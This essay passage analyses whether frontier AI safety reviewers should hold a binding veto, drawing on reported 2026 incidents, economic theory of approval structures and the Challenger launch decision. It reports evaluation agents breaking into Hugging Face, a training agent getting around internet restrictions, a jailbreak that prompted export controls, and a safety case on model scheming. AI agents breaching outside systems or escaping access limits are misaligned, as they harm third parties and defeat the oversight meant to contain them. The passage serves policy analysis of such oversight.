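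The closest any company has come to disclosing a refusal by its safety body is Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally requested two delays. A request for a delay is milder than a refusal, and the testimony did not include the reasons an outsider would need to judge whether the committee was right. The Deployment Safety Board may have refused two of the three enhancements to GPT-4, but that became public through a journalist's book. In its announcements about Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI explained why it had doubts about the models but did not publish its reviewers' recommendations.

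### Who could have stopped OpenAI's evaluations

CyberScoop reported that the attack on Hugging Face, the most serious incident of 2026, came mainly from a research model that only a few OpenAI employees used. OpenAI never meant to release the model, so no release reviewer would have seen it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues, describing the findings of a UN-mandated scientific panel, report that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), also put the first signs weeks before the attack. The engineers could presumably have asked for a halt, but a right to stop the work would not have helped them until someone had worked out what the traffic meant.

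There was a better opportunity in early July. OpenAI had interrupted the evaluations and rebuilt a service that the agents had been misusing, and it resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face that weekend. The interruption shows that somebody at OpenAI had the authority to halt the runs, and somebody decided it was safe to restart them. If an independent reviewer had needed to approve the restart, OpenAI would have had to explain what had gone wrong and why the repair was enough. The reviewer might still have accepted a poor explanation, since the engineers believed it themselves.

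Nobody outside OpenAI could have stopped the runs. Hugging Face, the victim, did stop the attack two days after detecting it, and OpenAI confirmed about ten days after the intrusion that its models were responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI later asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate. It limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune noted in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis therefore covers the week of the attack but not the weeks in May when engineers first saw the traffic.

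In a second incident, on 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI got around restrictions on its internet access. A human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether they ought to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI's published rule for such runs gives staff 30 minutes to show that an alert is a false alarm.

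Staff hesitated partly because the automatic system had not acted, which they could reasonably have taken to mean that the run was allowed to continue. The right to stop a run needs to belong to a particular person on duty and come with an instruction about what to do when in doubt.

OpenAI's next response was much firmer. Its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. When that assumption failed, the company abandoned the model. It also paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its systems further. These steps were costly, and no outside body had ordered them, which counts against the view that executives will never stop for safety. The company also used its safety case as intended, because it had written down beforehand what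 had to be true and stopped when it learned otherwise.

Anthropic also discovered incidents late, when it searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. It eventually found four in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. Meta also said that its models had broken into real systems during pre-release testing.

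Florida is one of two states that have gone to court. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June and later asked for a temporary injunction. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, the injunction would stop the company from deploying new models without external safety verification. Engadget reported that it would stop the company from training new models without independent oversight, which would be a much wider power. Under either version, a court would impose the kind of outside approval that no company has accepted voluntarily.

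California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If the case depends on what was foreseeable, then what the engineers saw in May and what OpenAI knew when it restarted the evaluations could become important evidence. That would give companies a reason to take internal warnings seriously, though it might also discourage them from writing those warnings down.

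### What safety staff have said about their influence

People who have worked on safety at OpenAI mostly describe losing influence gradually. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control future systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He said safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and his team was struggling to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the company's total computing power. A team that can't run its experiments for lack of computing power will have less to say about whether a model is safe.

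Two years later, in an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, David Robinson criticized the pace of releases. Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. The essay argued that releasing systems, finding problems and then strengthening safeguards makes periodic failures inevitable, and that these failures grow as models improve. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, Robinson said that companies should work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, and that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside.

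OpenAI replied that it was working to keep its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage. It said that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and it had just done both. Robinson blamed the company's culture more than a missing rule, The News International reported in *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. If Robinson is right, a binding review would be of limited help, because it could force a company to wait for a particular test but could not make people in a hurry curious about strange network traffic.

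The dispute over three dismissals is harder to judge. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted by The Indian Express in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said the only reason the company gave was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and that it provided no details and nothing in writing. Balesni reported a similar accusation of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and believed the three were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

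OpenAI denied this. It said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what they had described. The company also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) carried the same defence. The researchers said they had spoken to outsiders in coordination with directors and senior executives. They acknowledged that Wang had once accidentally opened a sensitive email, and said Wang had told an executive about it.

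Without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, outsiders can't tell which side is right. The researchers sent their letter to OpenAI's directors, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, among others. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for abandoning it, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors the following month, which suggests that their fear was mistaken or that the letter helped. The case still shows how vulnerable an inside reviewer is. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, colleagues who heard only that it had fired its main contact with METR might well become more careful about what they told the next investigator.

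### The US government's interventions of June 2026

The US government has forced a company to withdraw frontier models, which no outside evaluator could do. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both. The order barred every foreign national from using them, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, as SiliconANGLE reported in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, treated the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

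The government cited urgent security concerns. The reported trigger was a jailbreak in Fable 5, a way of getting the model to answer requests it should refuse. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Senior officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify removing them for everyone. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes this exchange and what followed.

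Amodei objected to how the government had made its decision. Earlier that month, he had proposed mandatory third-party testing under which governments could block high-risk models. After the order, Anthropic repeated that governments should be able to stop unsafe deployments, but said the process should be fair, clear and based on technical facts.

Anthropic had some reason to complain. White House officials at first told WIRED that the models could return only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible. A company can show that it has blocked one jailbreak and report how many hours testers spent looking for others, but it can't prove that nobody will ever find another. A requirement that no model can meet amounts to a ban, and the government did not keep to this requirement.

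After two weeks of negotiation, the department let about 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Four days later it withdrew the controls altogether. Anthropic had by then added a safeguard against the original jailbreak, and the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributed the reversal to the company's additional safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means goods ending up with the wrong people, which has little to do with whether a safeguard works. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

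Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared standard for judging how severe a jailbreak is. No such standard existed on 12 June, so nobody outside the government could check whether Fable 5 had failed a test that other companies' models would have passed.

The government put milder pressure on OpenAI. Near the end of June, the White House asked the company to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of organisations that officials had vetted. OpenAI had planned no such limit but agreed. Compliance was formally voluntary, but the government had just shown what it could do to a company that refused. In a leaked memo, Altman wrote that this was not OpenAI's preferred method and that he hoped to work out something more sustainable.

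Critics objected mainly to the lack of a process. A bipartisan group of four House members demanded to know the legal basis for the controls on Anthropic. Legion LegalTech, a company with developers in Canada, sued the government over the harm to its business. Dean Ball, who wrote much of the administration's 2025 AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, said the government's approval requirements changed constantly and were secret "even to the administration itself".

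On 3 August five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, asked the administration to explain its policy within 30 days. MeriTalk reported that they argued in their letter that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers towards Chinese models, which anyone can download and American officials cannot switch off. The senators wanted Congress to set out the process for restricting models in law, but they did not ask the government to give up such restrictions. Lawmakers have since proposed several bills to establish a process.

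The senators' economic argument is plausible, though an outage of less than three weeks is little evidence of where customers will go. Their complaint about secrecy is stronger. In an executive order of 2 June, the president had asked companies to submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before giving them to outside partners, and had told agencies to create a framework for the tests. The White House met its deadline for the framework, but when the senators wrote, it had not disclosed what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it.

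## Theoretical arguments for and against binding review

A published process for restricting models would not settle whether a reviewer's objection should be final. Since the 1980s, economists have studied a simplified version of this question, asking whether a project should need approval from one person or from two.

### One approval or two

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) shows that the way an organisation arranges the people who judge projects affects whether it more often rejects good projects or accepts bad ones. In a "hierarchy", a project needs approval from one manager and then another, while in a "polyarchy" either manager can start a project alone. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) explains that if the managers judge in the same way under both arrangements, the hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects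 more good ones.

Binding review turns a developer and a reviewer into a hierarchy. Suppose the developer's own checks pass 95 per cent of safe designs and 40 per cent of unsafe ones, while the reviewer passes 90 per cent of safe designs and 20 per cent of unsafe ones. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones for frontier models. Suppose also that the developer's and reviewer's errors are independent, so the reviewer is no more likely to miss a flaw when the developer has missed it.

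Under binding review, a design needs both approvals, so the company releases 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 per cent of safe designs and 0.40 × 0.20 = 8 per cent of unsafe ones.

Now suppose the review is advisory and the company heeds half of the objections, chosen at random. The reviewer objects to 10 per cent of the safe designs that the developer passed, so the company drops 5 per cent of them and releases 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 per cent of all safe designs. The reviewer objects to 80 per cent of the unsafe designs that the developer passed, so the company drops 40 per cent of them and releases 0.40 × 0.60 = 24 per cent of all unsafe designs.

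To compare the two arrangements, let $L$ be the cost of releasing an unsafe design, $D$ the cost of wrongly blocking a safe one, and $p$ the share of designs that are unsafe. Write $a_s$ and $a_u$ for the shares of safe and unsafe designs that the company releases under advisory review, and $b_s$ and $b_u$ for the same shares under binding review. Binding review is better when

$$\frac{L}{D} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{a_s - b_s}{a_u - b_u}$$

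If 2 per cent of designs are unsafe, the right-hand side is 49 × 0.0475 ÷ 0.16, or about 14.5. So binding review is better if releasing an unsafe design is more than about 14.5 times as bad as blocking a safe one.

Whether a frontier model meets that condition depends on guesses. Suppose a needless block costs 1 billion dollars and an unsafe release has a one in 14 chance of causing 200 billion dollars of damage, which is on the scale covered by OpenAI's policy on severe harm. The two arrangements would then do about equally well. A block that delays a launch by three weeks should cost much less than one that cancels it, which favours binding review. But the result is very sensitive to $p$, which nobody knows. If 10 per cent of designs are unsafe, the break-even ratio of expected damage to the cost of a needless block falls to about 2.7, and if only 0.2 per cent are, it rises to about 148.

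The result doesn't depend on the company heeding exactly half of the objections. Among designs that the developer passes and the reviewer rejects, there are about 14.5 safe ones for every unsafe one. A company that heeds objections at random stops some share of these designs, with the same ratio of safe to unsafe on average. If stopping half of them is worthwhile, stopping all of them is better, and if it isn't, the company should ignore the reviewer.

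The case for advisory review therefore depends on whether executives can tell sound objections from mistaken ones. If they heed 80 per cent of the sound objections and 20 per cent of the mistaken ones, the ratio rises to about 58. If they do the reverse, perhaps because serious flaws take longest to fix, it falls to about 3.6. An executive with a launch date to meet may well understand the objections and still choose badly between them.

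### How many people should be able to say no

A panel can give each of its members a veto. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any one station holds the rocket. Sah worked out when a panel should require unanimous approval like this. If members make both kinds of mistake equally often, unanimity is best only when the panel is small and accepting every project would cause a large loss. Because the developer has already screened the designs, the panel in the earlier example would see about 116 safe ones for every unsafe one. Every member should have a veto only if an unsafe release would do well over 116 times as much harm as a wrong block.

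Sah also thought vetoes were especially likely to block unfamiliar ideas. Almost every major office equipment company except Xerox failed to see a market for photocopying. Two economics journals rejected Black and Scholes' paper on pricing financial derivatives, though one later accepted it. If the technical, marketing and financial groups in a company can each veto a project, good inventions may not get through, and inventors may stop proposing them. These are examples of people misjudging an idea's value, which a safety reviewer doesn't need to judge. But frontier models are unfamiliar too, and a reviewer can mistake novelty for danger.

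Extra reviewers also cost money. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) weighs the benefit of more evaluation against its cost, and the same trade-off applies to how much testing each reviewer does.

### When the reviewer relies on the developer's tests

The 8 per cent figure depends heavily on the developer and the reviewer making independent errors. Their errors would not be independent if the reviewer mostly read the developer's test results. For example, if the developer's testers never removed the model's refusals, their report would make a dangerous model look safe to both. If the reviewer passed 70 per cent of the unsafe designs that the developer passed, binding review would let through 0.40 × 0.70 = 28 per cent of unsafe designs.

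| Arrangement | Safe designs released | Unsafe designs released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer alone | 95% | 40% |
| Advisory review, independent errors, half of objections heeded | 90.25% | 24% |
| Binding review, independent errors | 85.5% | 8% |
| Binding review, reviewer relies on the developer's tests | 85.5% | 28% |

A reviewer who can veto a design but relies on the designers' evidence thus stops fewer unsafe designs and blocks more safe ones than an adviser who runs separate tests and is ignored half the time.

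Reviewers can protect their independence by forming a view before they read the developer's. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows one way to do this. Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The safety case argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers first read it separately, then drew up their own list of ways the model could cause harm. They recommend that reviewers compare such a list with the developer's. But they had little contact with Google DeepMind and no access to any hazard analysis behind the published argument, so they could criticise the reasoning more easily than the facts.

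### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a subordinate investigates possible projects and recommends one, and a boss can overrule the recommendation. If the boss has learned what the projects would do, the boss picks the best one. Otherwise, the boss accepts the recommendation for fear of picking something worse, and the subordinate has real authority without formal authority.

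A reviewer who has a veto but lacks information or time is in much the same position as the uninformed boss. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the finished document usually have to accept it. OpenAI's nine days of safety testing for GPT-4o would have left a reviewer with a veto in a similar position.

Their model also gives a reason not to overrule people too often. Let $E$ be the chance that the boss becomes informed, $e$ the chance that the subordinate does, and $b$ the subordinate's benefit from getting the project they prefer. The subordinate investigates until the expected gain from a little more effort equals its cost:

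$$(1-E)\,b = g'(e)$$

Here $g'(e)$ is the cost of slightly raising the chance of success. When the boss is better informed, $E$ rises, the left-hand side falls, and the subordinate puts in less effort because the boss is more likely to overrule the result. With an invented cost function, $g(e) = \tfrac{1}{2}be^2$, the subordinate's chance of being informed is $1-E$. If the boss's chance rises from 30 to 60 per cent, the subordinate's falls from 70 to 40 per cent. More oversight therefore slightly lowers the chance that at least one of them understands the project, from 79 to 76 per cent.

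A developer might likewise investigate an AI model less thoroughly, and tell the reviewer less, if the reviewer would make the final decision. In the theoretical model, a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from the boss's does better by keeping quiet, whereas someone the boss cannot overrule always benefits when the boss is better informed. A developer may therefore tell an adviser things that it would not tell a reviewer with a veto.

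These objections to an open-ended veto are serious, but they are much weaker in two situations that Aghion and Tirole describe. If everyone knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing, as with tax evasion, more checking makes people behave better. Unlike a general power to reject models that seem too risky, a requirement to test the model without its refusals is of this kind, since the developer knows what to do and gains nothing by doing less of it.

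In the other situation, some projects would do harm and the subordinate can supply evidence that the boss can verify. An uninformed boss can then refuse to approve anything until the subordinate has ruled out the harmful projects. This favours an approval rule over a veto, because a reviewer who can withhold approval can make the developer produce the missing information.

### Assessing a risk and deciding to take it

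People can agree on how dangerous a frontier model is and still disagree about whether to accept the danger. Economists leave out this kind of disagreement when they treat a bad project as bad for everyone who judges it. American regulators of cancer-causing chemicals had the same problem in the 1970s, and Congress asked for a study of whether to separate the science from the policy. The result was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983).

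The council defined risk assessment as using facts to work out how exposure to a hazard affects health. It has up to four steps: finding out whether a chemical causes harm, how the harm varies with dose, how much of the chemical people encounter, and how large and uncertain the resulting risk is. Risk management means choosing what to do about the risk, considering engineering, costs, politics and social concerns. Technical review of an AI model is close to risk assessment, and risk acceptance is part of risk management.

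The council wanted regulators to keep the two clearly distinct, but it advised against moving the assessors to a separate organisation. It compared four federal agencies and found no clear advantage in any one structure, though it admitted that the agencies' differences made them hard to compare. Assessors needed to know which policies were under consideration, and officials needed to hear from them how weak the evidence was. The council thought the main problem was a shortage of data, which moving the assessors would not fix.

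The council also wanted independent scientists to examine important assessments before an agency acted. But its recommendations, published by the National Academies, state that a panel's critique "should not be binding". The agency was responsible for its decision, so it had to keep the authority to make it. It should answer serious criticism publicly, and a court might later consider the answer. In the Tuesday launch example, the scientists could demand a written reply.

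The council's reasoning supports having experts advise a public authority that can bind companies. Opponents of binding review of AI could reasonably cite it, but it gives little support to a manufacturer overruling the experts. The agency in the council's scheme was a public body that could itself restrict a chemical and did not sell it, while an AI company's chief executive is in the manufacturer's position.

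### Can a technical body bind without making the value judgement?

The council conceded that no risk assessment is free of policy choices. Estimating the effect of a low dose from experiments at high doses requires choosing a mathematical curve, and a cautious choice can make the chemical look more dangerous. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports a complaint in the US government's 1990 regulatory programme that assessors were hiding margins of safety inside apparently scientific estimates. On this view, choosing a margin is a value judgement that belongs to the officials who manage the risk.

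The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had to make such a judgement because the safety case was about "severe harm" but did not define it. Google DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide what counts as severe. The reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

Their choice of threshold for severe harm affected a technical finding about whether one premise of the safety case was false. The premise was that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives two software failures as counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost at least 2 billion dollars in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than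 460 million dollars after releasing bad code. Only the CrowdStrike failure was severe by the reviewers' definition, and probably neither was by OpenAI's, which starts at hundreds of billions of dollars.

Deciding how much testing is enough raises the same difficulty, because a statistician can calculate how high a model's rate of giving dangerous help might still be, but not how high a rate the public should accept. If testers make 60 independent attempts to get such help and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be nearly 5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Getting that upper limit below 1 per cent takes about 300 attempts, all of them failures.

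A technical body can avoid most of these judgments if someone accountable makes them beforehand. The National Research Council proposed written guidelines that would set the method before any particular chemical was assessed, with room for exceptional evidence. An AI guideline could specify which harm to test for, how many attempts are required and which version of the model to test. The reviewer would then only have to determine whether the testers had followed it. If the guideline requires only "adequate" testing, a reviewer with a veto has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

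*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), which proposes letting institutions veto others' uses of research, also ties the veto to risk categories written in advance. But the risks would have to be credible and documented. The reviewer on Tuesday has documented only a gap in the evidence, so the model would launch under that rule. The proposal would also exempt research itself from the veto, which makes little sense for AI models that can do damage during training.

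No guideline will cover every case. When a case isn't covered, reviewers could refer the question to whoever wrote the guideline, though this would cause some delay. Alternatively, only the reviewers' finding could be binding, and a body entitled to accept risk for the public could decide whether to launch the model.

### Blame for harm and blame for delay

Even with a clear standard, reviewers may be too cautious. Everyone will know who approved a model that helps someone commit an attack, but if reviewers delay a model that would have helped hospitals, the patients who lose out may never find out. Critics of drug regulators make the same complaint.

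In the worked example with independent errors, about 524 safe designs pass both checks for every unsafe one. A reviewer who feared one bad approval more than 524 needless delays would block every design, even those that passed the reviewer's own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing to operate on the sick. They would judge a reviewer by whether the reviewer disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings, even if the outcome was bad. Deadlines and a right of appeal would also help, because the reviewer would have to explain a delay while it is happening.

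Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, warns of "authority without consequence" and argues that whoever bears the consequences of an action should have the final say. Wang is writing mainly about businesses that use AI agents, promotes a control system from the author's earlier work, and accepts stronger control by developers over dangerous capabilities. The principle counts against giving the final say to a reviewer who loses nothing by delaying a launch, but it counts at least as much against giving it to the developer, because most victims of a biological attack would be strangers to the company. Executives are also biased in the opposite direction from reviewers, because they gain from a launch immediately and the harm may come later or never.

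### Capture and shared responsibility

Reviewers can also be too lenient. Regulated companies sometimes "capture" their regulators, who come to share the companies' outlook or hope to work for them. A veto gives companies more reason to win reviewers over. In the example, a captured reviewer who approved everything would let through 40 per cent of unsafe designs, the same as having no reviewer, but the public would believe the designs had been independently checked.

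The National Research Council's rules for scientific panels barred people from serving if they worked for the agency under review, had a substantial interest in the substance being reviewed, or if they or their employers had taken a public position on it. Applied strictly to AI, the last rule would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models. A panel would probably have to accept some of them and disclose their interests.

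A second approval can also make both parties careless. Sah notes that a judge whose approval is final should usually set a stricter standard than one whose approval leads to another check. If the developer relaxed until it passed 60 per cent of unsafe designs, and the reviewer, trusting the developer, passed 40 per cent of those, binding review would let through 24 per cent, no better than the advisory arrangement. To stop committees from spreading responsibility too thinly, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording a named owner for every decision. With two approvals, each signer should also state what they personally checked, so that neither can later claim to have relied on the other.

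### Rivals that nobody reviews

Companies most often object that a veto over one developer does little if others carry on. The theory supports this objection, because competing developers form a polyarchy, in which a dangerous ability reaches the public if any one of them releases it.

Suppose four companies each build an unsafe design of the same kind. Each company's own check has a 40 per cent chance of missing the danger, an outside reviewer has a 20 per cent chance, and all errors are independent. If the companies rely on their own checks, the chance that at least one design is released is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 per cent. Binding review lowers that chance only to 80 per cent if one company accepts it, to 53 per cent if a law covers three companies and the fourth is abroad, and to 28 per cent if all four accept it. Real companies use similar methods and would often miss the same flaws, so the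 true differences are probably smaller.

The objection is therefore a better reason to extend review to every developer that a law can reach than to have no review. A company's model can also be dangerous in ways its rivals' models are not, and in that case the company's reviewer makes a much larger difference, cutting the chance of release from 40 to 8 per cent. Review across borders is harder but has precedents. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites.

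### No agreed standard to apply

Supporters of binding review admit that the science is not ready for all of it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes giving a board of technical experts binding authority over a hypothetical government AI project, but describes the science of evaluating models as at an early stage and many company thresholds as poorly defined. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes setting cautious thresholds while research improves them. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for requiring approval of frontier models, but only after regulators lay the groundwork.

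Without a standard, whoever holds a veto can demand the impossible, as White House officials did when they asked Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could get around its safeguards. Companies can't plan for such demands, and a court could not tell a sound refusal from an arbitrary one.

But reviewers can often show that an argument is incomplete before anyone has agreed on what "safe" means. Google DeepMind's safety case covered "internal deployment" but didn't specify whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers didn't need a theory of AI safety to notice this gap, and Google DeepMind could have fixed it by adding a paragraph.

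## Accident investigations in which experts were overruled

Investigators of fatal accidents can question witnesses, read e-mails and listen to recordings of meetings, so they can often work out hour by hour how somebody decided to go ahead against expert advice. Outsiders usually learn much less about disputes inside AI companies.

Accident investigations find cases where experts were overruled, but also cases where their advice never reached the decision-maker or nobody asked for it. A veto is an obvious remedy when managers hear a warning and reject it, but it does little for an expert whose warning stops two levels below the person who decides.

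### Challenger and the 53-degree limit

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Burning gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. The company Morton Thiokol built the boosters in sections and sealed each joint with a pair of rubber O-rings. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the company's work.

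On the afternoon before Challenger's final launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident why this had worried them. On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at about 53°F (12°C), and more soot had blown past the main rings than on any other flight. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained that the main ring would seal more slowly in the cold because cold rubber is hard, and pressing it into a gap is like using a brick instead of a sponge. If the ring had not sealed within about 0.17 seconds of ignition, the joint might have flexed too far for the backup ring to work.

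The evidence had gaps. A joint had leaked soot on another flight at 75°F (24°C), so cold was not the whole explanation. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he couldn't, though he had been trying since October to get data on how quickly the rubber sprang back. The engineers said that nobody had shown the joint would work below 53°F, without claiming to know that it would fail. Similarly, the reviewer of the Tuesday launch says that nobody has yet shown the model to be safe enough.

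Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, presented their recommendation not to launch below 53°F to NASA in a telephone conference that evening. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, supported it. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol therefore had a veto in practice, but its managers gave it up before midnight.

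Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, had objected that NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature and that Thiokol wanted to create one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He said a 53-degree limit might ground the shuttle until April. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, and they took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive there, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through the case again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

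Four managers, Lund among them, made the decision without polling the engineers. They relied on the backup ring and on tests in which an O-ring still sealed after technicians had cut away about three times as much rubber as any flight had eroded. Kilminster went back to the call and recommended launching.

Lund told the commission that Thiokol normally had to prove its boosters were ready, but that evening it had tried and failed to prove that they were not. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that no such proof was possible. Five of the six joints of this kind held the next morning, so a "proof" that all six would fail would have been wrong about five.

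The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Boisjoly thought the decision was wrong but accepted that managers had the right to make it once they had heard the engineers. Challenger is therefore an odd example of experts who lacked a veto, since their company had one but the managers who could use it depended on NASA for business.

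The officials with the final say on the launch never heard about the dispute. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, chose not to take it higher. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, about bad weather where ships were waiting to recover the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings, because he considered that question settled. Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight, and Gene Thomas, the launch director, did not know either. Thomas testified that they would not have launched if they had known.

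### Six waivers before the last flight

The sociologist Diane Vaughan puts less weight on that evening. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argues that engineers and managers had grown used over years to damage the joint was never meant to suffer. Each time a shuttle came home with eroded O-rings, they took its return as evidence that this much erosion was tolerable. She calls this the "normalization of deviance". On this account, the managers were following NASA's usual procedures on the night of 27 January and did not think they were gambling with anyone's life.

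The commission found that NASA had classed the booster's O-rings since December 1982 as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after the main seal in a nozzle joint failed, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy had the power to waive the constraint and did so for six flights in a row. The readiness papers for Challenger's last flight were several inches thick but did not mention the O-rings. Marshall had also stopped treating O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so its staff did not have to report each case to Aldrich.

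Thiokol's engineers had adapted too. Boisjoly explained to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident why he had been comfortable with flying in ordinary weather. In its chapter on the joint's history, the commission described managers who first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it and finally accepted it as a flight risk, but it mainly blamed managers for not warning their superiors. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, that interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident.

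Vaughan and the commission can both be right, because the joint's history explains why NASA was flying it at all, and the telephone conference explains why NASA flew it on such a cold morning. But the two explanations call for different remedies. With a veto, Boisjoly would have stopped the launch on 28 January, but he probably would not have grounded the shuttle in warmer weather, since he had gone along with those flights. Reviewers who work closely with a project can come to share its idea of what is normal, even if they hold a veto.

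If Vaughan is right, it matters more who can grant waivers. If someone outside the booster project had held that power, they would have had six chances to ask why NASA kept waiving the same constraint. An AI company could get into the same habit by releasing successive models without testing them with their refusals removed, and treating each month without an incident as evidence that the test was unnecessary.

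### Columbia and the missing pictures

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board consulted Vaughan and found that NASA had got used to falling foam in much the same way. Pieces of the insulating foam on the shuttle's external fuel tank regularly broke off during launch. Engineers originally considered this dangerous because a thumbnail could mark parts of the shuttle's heat shield, according to the board's *Decision Making at NASA*. After 22 years, managers treated foam damage as something to repair after landing.

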